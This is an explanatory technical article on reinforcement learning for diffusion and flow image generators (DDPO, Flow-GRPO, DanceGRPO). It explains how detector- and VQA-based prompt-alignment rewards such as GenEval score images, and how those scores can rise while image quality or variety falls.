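# Reward hacking when diffusion and flow image models are trained on prompt-alignment scores

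## What is being trained, and what counts as reward hacking?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Most well-known open generators are diffusion or flow models, which learn from huge collections of captioned images. They can make realistic pictures but are unreliable about details of the prompt, such as the number of objects, which object has which colour, and where objects are relative to each other. Since 2023, researchers have tried to fix this with reinforcement learning. A program scores how well each generated image matches its prompt, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring images more likely. Because the score is only a stand-in for what people want from a picture, training can raise it while the pictures get worse, which is called reward hacking.

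### From noise to image

Diffusion training adds random noise to a real image in small steps until only noise remains. A network learns to undo one step at a time, given the noisy image, the caption and how far the process has gone. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as a random draw from a bell curve. The network predicts the centre of the curve and the sampler fixes its width in advance, so every step adds a little randomness.

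A flow model learns a velocity instead. Training mixes a real image $x_0$ with a field of random noise $x_1$: $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, so that $t=0$ is the image and $t=1$ is the noise. As $t$ increases, the mixture changes at a constant velocity, $x_1 - x_0$, which the network learns to predict from the mixture, the time and the prompt. Suppose one pixel has the value 0.8 in the image and −0.4 in the noise. The velocity is −1.2, so going back from noise to image in 40 equal steps adds 0.03 each time, which takes the pixel from −0.4 to 0.8. When the model makes a new picture, it has no target image, so its prediction is in effect an average over all the images that could have produced the current mixture, and the path bends as the picture takes shape. Forty steps is the default for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the flow model that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained with rewards in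 *Flow-GRPO*.

In ordinary flow sampling, the prompt and the starting noise fully determine the image, and a number called the seed determines the noise. Changing the seed changes more than the picture's details. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects in various settings, using five seeds and 480 images per seed, and had a vision-language model count the objects. The best seed was right 41.0% of the time and the worst 28.3%. On other object categories the gap was wider, at 38.3% against 17.5%. Much of the difference seems to come from layout. Some seeds tend to spread the objects out, for example in a two-by-two grid, while others tend to crowd them into a small area, where some go missing.

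### What pretrained models get wrong

GenEval is a benchmark of 553 short prompts that uses an object detector to grade the generated images. Its scores show how uneven the models' skills are before any reward training. The figures below, from Liu and colleagues, are the share of images that pass for three generators at that stage.

| GenEval skill | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
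|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Two objects | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Colours | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Counting | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Colours on two objects | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Position | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

All three models can draw a thing. Arranging things is another matter, and each kind of failure seems to have its own causes.

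Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2025), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, attribute counting errors to the architecture. Attention, the mechanism that relates parts of the image to words of the prompt, processes everything in parallel and has no explicit counter, so numbers have to be represented in continuous weights. Accuracy drops quickly as the number grows. In tests by Li and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew the right number of objects 75.0% of the time for two, 43.3% for three, 29.2% for four, 23.3% for five and 16.7% for six. Vatsa and colleagues describe the error as growing faster than linearly with the count. If error means the share of wrong images, these figures don't fit that description, because the share rises from 25% to 57% between two and three objects but only from 77% to 83% between five and six.

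Image captions rarely contain words for spatial position, which gives models few examples to learn them from. *Getting it Right* (Chatterjee, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues, 2024) searched the captions of LAION, a very large web-scraped collection of images and text, and found "left" in 0.27% of them and "below" in 0.05%. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (2023) puts spatial prepositions such as "under" or "left of" at about 0.2% of captions. But the scarcity of these words can't be the only problem. The number of objects in the training images also seems to matter. When Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on just 444 images with spatial captions and more than 18 objects each, its score on a separate spatial benchmark rose from 0.151 to 0.213. Fine-tuning it instead on another 444 images with spatial captions but fewer than six objects each lowered the score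 to 0.131.

Image models can put a requested colour on the wrong object. *Color Bind* (Shomer Chai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely models match exact named colours. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the right colour 51% of the time for one object and 28% for two objects in very different colours; FLUX.1-dev fell from 56% to 49%. Asked for a hot-pink suitcase and a tomato-coloured hat, one model produced a tomato-coloured suitcase. Accepting either requested colour on either object about doubled Stable Diffusion 2.1's accuracy on these pairs, from 0.26 to 0.5, so a good part of the error is the right colour on the wrong object. *TIE* (2026) attributes some of this to CLIP, the text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers in the Stable Diffusion family, because its encoding often fails to preserve which attribute belongs to which object.

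Newer models have narrowed these gaps but not closed them. *DynEval* (July 2026) finds that counting is still among the hardest skills for current generators, and that binding is weakest when the prompt contradicts ordinary expectations about the world.

### From imitation to rewards

Pretraining teaches a model to produce images like those in its training set when given similar captions. Users want something else, and this is the starting point of DDPO, the method developed by Black and colleagues. Their clearest example is file size. People almost never caption a picture with its size in kilobytes, so a prompt can't be used to request a small file, but a program can easily measure the size of any image. Prompts that use "left of" have a milder version of the same problem.

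One way to improve prompt alignment is to fine-tune the model on better examples. Chatterjee and colleagues did this with new captions. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on its own images from reliable seeds, after correcting the captions of miscounted ones, which raised its counting accuracy from 37.5% to 51.3%. Both approaches need someone to assemble images that match their captions, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's output. The model makes several images for a prompt, the scorer rates them, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Liu and colleagues also tried plain fine-tuning on the highest-scoring image of each group, but it performed much worse than their reinforcement learning method on the same reward.

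The method needs some successes to learn from. Before training, Stable Diffusion 1.4 never managed "a dolphin riding a bike", and Black and colleagues note that this prompt would probably never have improved if the model had trained on it alone, because every attempt would have failed equally. It improved because the model also trained on easier prompts, and the skill carried over.

The two main kinds of prompt-alignment reward are detector rewards and visual question answering (VQA) rewards. A detector reward runs an object detector on the image and compares the objects, counts, colours and positions it finds with the prompt. A VQA reward asks a vision-language model questions about the image and turns the answers into a score. Developers often add a score from a model that predicts which images people will like, but this measures general appeal more than how well the image matches the prompt.

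Four generators recur in the experiments. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the oldest, is a diffusion model and the base for the DDPO work. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, from Stability AI, and FLUX.1-dev, from Black Forest Labs, are flow models released in 2024. FLUX.2-klein is a 2026 Black Forest Labs model, and *Flow-DPPO* (2026) uses its nine-billion-parameter base version. Before any reward training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 12.4 on GenEval 2, the newer version of the GenEval benchmark, and FLUX.1-dev scores 23.3, so both have plenty of room to improve. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts over 200 papers since mid-2025 in the line of work that Flow-GRPO began.

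### Proxy and true goal

The first formal definition of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the proxy reward, which training optimises, from the true reward, which is what the designers care about. A proxy is hackable if two behaviours exist, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the two rewards rank in opposite order:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{while}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

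where $J$ is the average reward a behaviour earns. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms. The owner values each room equally but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then earns 1 from the proxy, and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would rather have the two rooms.

By this standard nearly every proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all possible behaviours, a proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. So the definition can show that something could go wrong, but not whether it did.

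The definition in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) is more useful here because it uses a base policy as the point of comparison. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of that base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. For example, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as people drive the way they normally do.

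In image training, the natural base policy is the reference model, the pretrained generator before reinforcement learning. A detector can seem reliable at the start of training because most of the reference model's images in which it finds four giraffes do show four presentable giraffes. This correlation can weaken during training because training changes which images the model draws.

Laidlaw's test needs a single true reward, and nobody has one for images. People care about the count, the realism, and the variety from one image to the next, and they weigh these differently. Suppose a model goes from getting the count right half the time to nearly always, but its animals start to look waxy. Whether it has fallen below its starting point depends on who wants the picture. Image-generation researchers mostly use the term "reward hacking" more loosely. Liu and colleagues apply it when the reward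 rises while image quality or diversity declines. *PAST* (2026), which calls the problem unresolved as of August 2026, similarly describes outputs that lack diversity or authenticity. Under this usage, a training run can qualify as reward hacking and still leave the model better at counting.

### Four giraffes

A detector can score images for the prompt "a photo of four giraffes" by drawing a box around everything it classifies as a giraffe and giving full marks for four boxes. A picture of four giraffes in dry grass, each with its own legs, gets four boxes and full marks. So does a picture of four giraffe-shaped things with smeared coats against a blank background, two of them sharing a leg. Training favours images that outscore others for the same prompt, so it does not favour the first picture over the second. If the blank background makes the shapes slightly easier to detect, training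 favours the second picture.

The pair is made up, but ties like this are common. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible defects, and scored them with several rewards. The detector reward scored the clean image higher in 46 pairs, the defective one higher in 13, and both the same in 143. A reward from a fine-tuned vision-language model gave equal scores in 149. They trained Janus-Pro, which is neither a diffusion nor a flow model, but this test involves only the scorers, so the result should carry over.

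Suppose the average score on giraffe prompts rises from 0.5 to 0.95. In the best case, the model has really improved. It now draws four giraffes when asked, the pictures look as good as before, and different seeds still give different scenes. Evidence for this has to come from something other than the training score. For example, Liu and colleagues rewarded Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium only for drawing two, three or four objects. Its accuracy on prompts for five or six objects still rose from 0.13 to 0.48.

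The score can also rise without any improvement in counting. The detector might return four boxes for a picture in which a person would count three giraffes and a stray neck. Detectors also reject good pictures. *EPIC* (2026) had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 images that GenEval's checker had failed, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them (83.7%) correct. GPT-5.5 makes mistakes too, but if the true share is anywhere near that, a model can gain points just by drawing giraffes in a style the detector recognises.

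In other cases the alignment gain is real but the images get worse. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval reward twice, once with a KL penalty (which discourages moving away from the reference model) and once without. Both runs raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. On DeQA, an automatic rating of visible distortion where higher is better, the reference model scored 4.07, the run with the penalty 4.01, and the run without it 2.77. In another run without the penalty, on a reward for human preference, the quality ratings did not fall, but the images lost variety, and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures.

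A single training run can move from the good case to a bad one. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern from earlier reinforcement learning experiments in which the proxy and true reward rise together for a while, then the true reward drops, sometimes suddenly, while the proxy keeps rising. The proxy reward curve therefore doesn't show when the true reward drops.

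## How does policy-gradient training change an image generator?

Each round of reward training generates and scores a new batch of images, then updates the network's weights one or more times. The updates use only each image's score and the path that produced it, not how the score depends on the pixels, so an object detector can serve as the reward.

### Denoising as a chain of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of states, actions and rewards. In DDPO, Black and colleagues put image generation into this form. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the slightly cleaner image that the model draws next. The chain begins with a prompt and a field of random noise. Every step earns a reward of zero except the last, which earns the score of the finished image. Maximising the total reward over the chain therefore amounts to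 maximising the average score,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x_0 \sim p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)}\left[\,r(x_0, c)\,\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $c$ for the prompt, $x_0$ for the finished image and $r$ for the scorer.

The chain matters because nobody can compute exactly how likely a diffusion model is to produce a given finished image. Too many noisy paths lead to the same picture. A single step is much simpler, because it is one draw from a bell curve with centre $\mu_\theta$ and fixed width $\sigma_t$:

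$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\; \sigma_t^2 I\right), \qquad \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}.$$

A computer can calculate the likelihood of a random draw exactly. Suppose an image has a single pixel, and at some step the network predicts a centre of 0.50, the width is 0.10 and the draw lands on 0.56. The draw is 0.06 from the centre, and the formula gives its likelihood.

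The older alternative ignores the denoising chain and repeats ordinary diffusion training on the finished images, with more weight on the ones that scored well. This approach has a weaker justification, because ordinary diffusion training only approximately maximises the likelihood of an image. Black and colleagues compared the two methods on rewards for small files, large files and aesthetic appeal, and DDPO reached higher scores on all three for the same number of scored images.

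### Turning a score into an update

The simplest version of DDPO uses a gradient that reinforcement learning researchers have known since 1992:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right].$$

Each term in the sum is the change in the weights that would make one step more likely, multiplied by the score of the image that the step led to. For a bell curve of fixed width, the only way to make a draw more likely is to move the centre towards it. In the one-pixel example, random noise moved the pixel up from the predicted centre of 0.50 to 0.56. If the image scores well, training moves the centre towards 0.56, so the network predicts a slightly higher value when it is given a similar noisy image and prompt.

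This formula has a practical drawback. It assumes that the images came from the current weights, so each batch is good for one update and then the model has to make new images, at 50 denoising steps apiece. The second version of DDPO reuses a batch by correcting for the change in the model since it made the images:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right].$$

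The fraction is the importance ratio, which measures how much more or less likely the updated model makes a step than the model that produced it, $\theta_{\text{old}}$. Because both models use the same width, the ratio depends only on how far the draw lies from each centre. *Flow-DPPO* gives the closed form:

$$\log \text{ratio} = \frac{\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_{\text{old}} \rVert^2 - \lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_{\theta} \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

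If an update moves the one-pixel centre from 0.50 to 0.51, the logarithm of the ratio is $(0.06^2 - 0.05^2)/0.02 = 0.055$, so the ratio is about 1.06.

The correction becomes unreliable when the new model has moved far from the old one, so Black and colleagues borrowed clipping from proximal policy optimisation, an earlier reinforcement learning method. Once a step's ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, any further gain from that step no longer affects the update. They needed a much narrower band than is usual elsewhere in reinforcement learning, from 0.9999 to 1.0001 (a clip range of 1e-4). In the one-pixel example, the centre can move only about 0.000017 towards the draw before the ratio reaches 1.0001.

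DDPO makes four updates per round, each on 64 of the round's 256 images. This version slightly outperformed the simpler one, and Black and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra updates.

The formula rarely uses the raw score $r$ directly, because an ordinary image for an easy prompt can outscore an excellent one for a hard prompt. Also, if every score is positive, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled image, and good images gain on bad ones only because their push is larger. DDPO keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the scores for each prompt, then subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so that each image is compared with others for the same prompt.

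Guidance complicates this training. Most text-to-image models run the network twice per step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference between the two predictions. Black and colleagues first trained only the prediction that uses the prompt, but performance deteriorated quickly after the first round, so they held the guidance strength constant and trained the combined prediction. In the notes to their code, Liu and colleagues now recommend training and generating images without guidance, because reward training in effect builds its benefit into the network.

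### Adding noise to a flow model

DDPO depends on the random draw at each step, but an ordinary flow sampler makes no such draw, so each noisy image has only one possible next image. The bell curve over next images then has zero width, so the likelihood formula divides by zero and the update has no alternatives to make more or less likely. Different seeds still give images with different scores, but that doesn't help much because the network doesn't control the seed.

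Flow-GRPO solves this by adding noise on purpose. The sampler follows the velocity, adds fresh random noise at each step, and applies a correction to make up for it. Written for one step from time $t$ to the slightly earlier time $t - \Delta t$, the rule is

$$m_t = x_t - \Delta t\,v_\theta - \Delta t\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat{x}_1, \qquad x_{t-\Delta t} = m_t + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\varepsilon,$$

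with

$$\hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta, \qquad \sigma_t = a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}.$$

Here $m_t$ is the centre of the step, $v_\theta$ is the predicted velocity, $\varepsilon$ is standard random noise and $\hat{x}_1$ is the network's current estimate of the noise the path started from. The correction removes slightly more of this estimated noise than the ordinary sampler would, to compensate for the new noise. The constant $a$ sets the overall noise level. According to *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models* (2026), it is 0.7 in the models Liu and colleagues released.

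The pixel from the earlier flow example has a value of 0.8 in the image and −0.4 in the noise. Halfway along, at $t = 0.5$, its value is 0.2 and its velocity is −1.2. With ten equal steps, the ordinary sampler would move it to 0.32. The noisy sampler removes slightly more noise, moving it to 0.34, then adds a random amount. The standard deviation of that random amount is 0.22, which is larger than the step itself. It falls from 0.66 at $t = 0.9$ to 0.07 at $t = 0.1$, so most of the exploration happens before the layout is settled.

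This correction preserves the marginals, meaning that at every noise level, the partly finished images from the noisy sampler have the same statistical distribution as those from the ordinary one, although the individual paths differ. This matters because the network has only learned to handle the kind of noisy images that ordinary sampling produces.

The match is exact only for infinitely small steps, and ten steps are far from that. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* that this sampler produces visibly noisy images. Reward models learned to judge clean images, so the noise makes their scores less reliable. Savani and colleagues designed a different stochastic sampler to reduce the problem. Liu and colleagues have since added another sampler to their code and say it notably improves GenEval results.

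Flow-GRPO generates training images in ten denoising steps to save computation, while the finished model uses 40. This works because training changes the velocity that the network predicts, and the 40-step sampler follows that same velocity without adding noise.

### Groups and advantages

The GRPO in Flow-GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method first developed for language models. DDPO compares an image's score with a running average for its prompt, while GRPO generates a group of images for the prompt at once and compares their scores with each other. Unlike many other reinforcement learning methods, GRPO does not train a second network to predict the expected score.

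The recommended setting is 24 images for each of 48 prompts, or 1,152 images per round. Each image gets an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean score of the group and $s$ is its standard deviation.

Suppose the prompt is "two red cups and one blue plate", the group has four images, and the scorer awards a quarter of a point each for the number of cups, their colour, the number of plates and their colour. The first image gets everything right and scores 1. The second has a green plate and the third has three cups, so each scores 0.75. The fourth has both faults and scores 0.5. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.177, so the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

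Generating the first image took ten random draws. For each draw, the update moves the network's predicted centre towards it with a weight of 1.41. For the fourth image, the update moves the centres away from the draws with the same weight. The second and third images have no effect. The second had the right number of cups, but the network learns nothing from this because the plate brought the image's total score down to the group's average.

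An image's advantage also depends on the other images in its group. Once training has raised the group's mean score to 0.95, an image that scores 0.75 gets a negative advantage, and the update makes the steps that produced it less likely. If all the images in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that round's update.

The released code departs slightly from the published formula. According to *CANDOR* (2026), it subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the entire batch, across all prompts. If the batch's standard deviation were 0.35, the four images would get advantages of +0.71, 0, 0 and −0.71. The published formula gives full-size advantages even when a group's images score almost the same, whereas dividing by the batch's standard deviation keeps those advantages small.

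The update makes all the steps that produced the first image more likely, so if that image happened to have a plain grey background, it reinforces steps towards grey along with steps towards two cups. Over thousands of images, such accidents mostly cancel out, because grey backgrounds appear about as often in low-scoring images as in high-scoring ones. But if a grey background makes cups easier for the detector to find, like the blank background behind the four giraffes, it appears more often in high-scoring images and its effect doesn't cancel.

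Every step of an image also shares the same advantage. Savani and colleagues object to this because early steps settle the layout, while late ones add texture and fine detail. If an early step gives an object the wrong colour and a later step corrects it, the final score is high and the update reinforces the mistake along with the correction. They scored the network's best guess of the finished image at every step and found that these scores often dip and recover. Their variant credits each step with the change in score it causes. The changes were largest in the early steps, and the variant learned faster than Flow-GRPO.

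### Two brakes

The full Flow-GRPO objective combines the advantages with clipping and a KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the importance ratio of a step, $\epsilon$ is the clip range, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *GRPO-Guard* (2026), a later variant, used a clip range of 1e-4 for its Flow-GRPO baseline, the same as in DDPO.

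In the cup example, the first image has a positive advantage, so raising the likelihood of its steps increases the objective until the ratio reaches 1.0001. Beyond that, the term is flat and the image no longer affects the weights. For the fourth image, this happens when the ratio falls to 0.9999. At the start of a round, the updated and old models are identical, so every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping can have an effect only from the second update on. DDPO makes four updates per round, and the settings that Liu and colleagues recommend give two.

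Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the model, but they measure its movement from different starting points. Clipping compares the model with the version that generated the current batch of images, which *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as frozen for one iteration. The updated model then generates the next batch and becomes the new reference. The KL penalty always compares the model with the original pretrained generator, and it grows as the mean of each step moves away from the original model's.

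Small shifts that clipping allows can add up over training. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Flow-GRPO's GenEval run took 5,600 training steps. In the one-pixel example, 5,600 shifts of 0.000017 in the same direction would move the centre by almost 0.1, the full width of the bell curve, though each shift would stay within the clip range. Clipping doesn't measure distance from the starting point, so it can't detect this drift. The KL penalty can, but a large enough gain in reward can outweigh it.

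Black and colleagues trained DDPO without a KL penalty. They looked through the saved versions of each model and picked the last one before the images began to deteriorate.

### DanceGRPO and other variants

*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the same month as Flow-GRPO, also combined GRPO with a noisy sampler. It applied the method to diffusion models, flow models and video generators. The two papers' main settings compare as follows.

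| Setting | DDPO | Flow-GRPO | DanceGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per round | 256 | 1,152 (48 prompts, 24 each) | 384 (32 prompts, 12 each) |
| Denoising steps in training | 50 | 10 | 50 for Stable Diffusion, 25 for FLUX.1-dev |
| Steps that the update uses | All | All | A random 60% |
| Basis of comparison | Running average for the prompt | The prompt's group | The prompt's group |
| Starting noise within a prompt | Different | Different, with an option to share | Shared |
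| Clip range | 1e-4 | 1e-4 | 1e-4 |
| KL penalty | None | Yes | Off by default |

DanceGRPO's most distinctive choice is to start all 12 images for a prompt from the same noise seed, so that they differ only through the noise the sampler adds along the way. Xue and colleagues report that separate starting noise always led to reward hacking and unstable training in their video experiments. Sharing the seed may also help with still images, because some seeds are much better than others at producing the right number of objects. When the images in a group have different seeds, part of the difference in their scores comes from the seeds, and the update reinforces the steps that followed a lucky one. A shared seed removes that source of error, but the model explores fewer starting points for each prompt.

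Xue and colleagues left out the KL penalty because it made little difference to performance in their tests. When they train on several rewards, they compute the advantages for each reward separately and then add them, so that a reward with a wide range of scores doesn't dominate. Flow-GRPO's code instead adds the rewards themselves, using weights the user sets.

They also tried DDPO's objective on flow models and found that it always diverged, which they present as evidence for the group-based approach. The comparison may not be entirely fair to DDPO, because they describe it as computing advantages globally, while Black and colleagues kept separate statistics for each prompt.

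DanceGRPO and Savani and colleagues reach similar conclusions about which steps matter. In DanceGRPO, the first 30% of the steps contributed most to the gains, though training on those alone gave worse results than training on all of them. Liu and colleagues later released a faster variant of their method that adds noise at only one or two randomly chosen steps and trains only on those. On a human-preference reward, the two-step version did better than the full method for the same number of training rounds, and the one-step version did slightly worse.

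Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, drop the chain of steps. They mix fresh noise into each finished image, measure the network's error in predicting the velocity, and use that error to estimate how likely the model is to produce the image. This works with any sampler, including the ordinary one without added noise, and the trainer no longer has to store the path. Their best version reached a GenEval score of 0.95 in under 90 GPU-hours, and they report that it was up to 4.6 times more efficient than Flow-GRPO.

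This seems to contradict Black and colleagues, who rejected the same kind of approximate likelihood in favour of exact steps. But the two experiments also differ in other ways. The older method that Black and colleagues tested gave images positive or zero weights, so it never pushed the model away from bad ones, whereas Choi and colleagues kept both positive and negative advantages. The older method also trained on 10,000 images per round, many of which came from a model that was out of date by the later updates. So the poor results in the earlier comparison may have come less from the approximation than from the rest of the method.

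### A fixed amount of noise

In both DDPO and Flow-GRPO, each denoising step samples from a Gaussian whose mean comes from the network and whose variance is set by the sampler. Training can therefore shift the mean but not change the variance. Policies for robot control often learn the variance as well, and a language model can learn to spread its probability over more or fewer words.

A model that rarely succeeds cannot widen its own search. If it gets a prompt right once in 100 images and all its failures score the same, a group of 24 images contains a success only about 21% of the time, and the other 79% of groups give no training signal. The people running the training can raise the noise level by hand, but only within limits. Xue and colleagues found that lowering the noise level from 0.3 weakened the results considerably, while raising it sometimes left the trained model producing noisy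 images.

Keeping the width of the noise at each step fixed during training doesn't preserve variety, because the network can still learn centres for those steps that steer every path to much the same picture, whatever noise was added earlier. After training, the ordinary sampler adds no noise, so all the variety between images for one prompt has to come from the seed.

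## What do detector and VQA rewards check, and what do they miss?

A reward does not train the model to keep or remove image features that never affect the score, so the details of each scorer matter, including its thresholds.

### How GenEval grades an image

The detector reward in Flow-GRPO's main experiment comes from *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), a benchmark built to compare finished models. Its prompts follow fixed templates, such as "a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave". They draw on 80 objects, because the detector, Mask2Former, was trained on the 80 categories of COCO, a large set of labelled photographs. For each object it finds, Mask2Former returns a category, a box, an outline and a confidence between 0 and 1.

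For most prompts the checker accepts any detection with a confidence above 0.3. For counting prompts it requires 0.9, because the detector tends to draw extra low-confidence boxes when a picture contains several objects of the same kind. The higher threshold raised agreement with human annotators on counting from 0.37 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the checker also ignores a fifth giraffe that is half hidden behind the others and detected with a confidence of 0.85, so the picture passes for a prompt that asks for four.

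To check a colour, the program crops the image to the object's box and paints everything outside the outline grey. CLIP then compares the crop with phrases such as "a photo of a red bicycle" for ten colours, and the program picks the colour whose phrase matches best. On prompts with two coloured objects, the program's agreement with human annotators (kappa) was 0.01 without cropping and masking and 0.49 with both, compared with 0.65 between human annotators. Because the program always picks one of the ten colours, it will often label a red bicycle with blue patches as red.

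Position depends only on the boxes. Object B is to the right of object A if

$$x_B > x_A + c\,(w_A + w_B), \qquad c = 0.1,$$

where $x$ is the horizontal centre of a box and $w$ its width. The other directions work the same way. The margin is there because people don't see two merged objects as being side by side.

The rule can fail a correct picture when one object belongs inside the other's box. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a suitcase under a table, where a correct picture would probably fail because the boxes overlap so much. By the published formula, the result depends on the suitcase's height. Suppose the table's box is 200 pixels tall and the suitcase stands on the floor between the legs. A suitcase 80 pixels tall has its centre 60 pixels below the table's, and the margin is 28, so it passes. A suitcase 140 pixels tall has its centre only 30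 pixels below, and the margin is 34, so it fails.

### The official rule and the strict rule

An image passes GenEval only if it satisfies every element of the prompt. Counting prompts require the exact number of objects, but Ghosh and colleagues set no upper limit for all other prompts, so an image with three books and two laptops passes for "a photo of a book and a laptop".

*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models* applies a stricter rule that requires exactly the requested number of every object on every prompt, so the picture with three books fails. The paper describes the official rule as accepting "at least" the requested number, which is right for every kind of prompt except counting. The same images score lower under the strict rule, so anyone comparing scores from two papers needs to know which rule each one used.

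### From pass or fail to partial credit

A pass-or-fail reward gives a group of 24 failed images nothing to learn from. Liu and colleagues therefore trained on a graded version. For counting it is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|\text{found} - \text{asked}|}{\text{asked}}.$$

For the prompt "four giraffes", the reward is 1 if the detector finds four giraffes, 0.75 if it finds three or five, and $1 - 5/4 = -0.25$ if it finds nine. As published, the formula has no lower limit, so an image with nine giraffes scores worse than an image with none, which gets 0.

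For prompts that specify colours or positions, Liu and colleagues give part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest only if the colour or position is also right. According to *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models*, the released code averages scores for each object's count, and for its colour and position where the prompt specifies them. The position score is all or nothing. The table shows what some pictures would earn under this scoring.

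| Prompt | Picture | Graded reward | Official rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four giraffes | Three giraffes | 0.75 | Fail |
| Four giraffes | Four giraffes | 1 | Pass |
| Four giraffes | Five giraffes | 0.75 | Fail |
| Four giraffes | Nine giraffes | −0.25 | Fail |
| A red bicycle | One blue bicycle | 0.5 | Fail |
| A toothbrush above a bus | Both, with the toothbrush below | 0.67 | Fail |
| A toothbrush above a bus | A bus alone | 0.33 | Fail |
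| A green bus and a purple microwave | Both, but the microwave is white | 0.75 | Fail |
| A green bus and a purple microwave | Both, with the colours swapped | 0.5 | Fail |
| A green bus and a purple microwave | A green bus alone | 0.5 | Fail |
| A book and a laptop | Three books and two laptops | −0.5 | Pass |

The sample output in yifan123's *reward-server*, which computes this reward for Flow-GRPO, fits the pattern. One of its two test images, from a prompt with two coloured objects, gets a graded score of 0.75 (three credits out of four) but 0 under both pass rules.

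Some of these rankings are hard to defend. Swapping the two colours lowers the reward as much as leaving out the microwave, although most people would say the picture with swapped colours is closer to the prompt. The last row is the hardest to defend, since the picture passes the benchmark but gets a lower training reward than a blank canvas. That mismatch is probably harmless, because training towards exact counts never lowers the official score, but it means the reward and the benchmark are slightly different tests, even though they share a detector.

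Partial credit also affects what the model learns from a group of images. If no image in a group puts the toothbrush above the bus, the highest-scoring ones are those that contain both objects. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models* points out that such a group pushes the model towards drawing both objects but gives no signal about how to arrange them.

### Rewards from vision-language models

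A detector limited to COCO's 80 categories can't check "a dolphin riding a bike", because COCO has no dolphin category and bounding boxes alone don't show whether one object is riding another. Vision-language models can handle prompts like this, and researchers have turned them into rewards in several ways.

Black and colleagues had LLaVA, an open vision-language model, write a short description of each image, then scored its similarity to the prompt with BERTScore. This method needs no questions about the prompt, but the score depends on what the description mentions. If LLaVA writes "several giraffes standing in a field", the image gets about the same reward whether it shows three giraffes or five.

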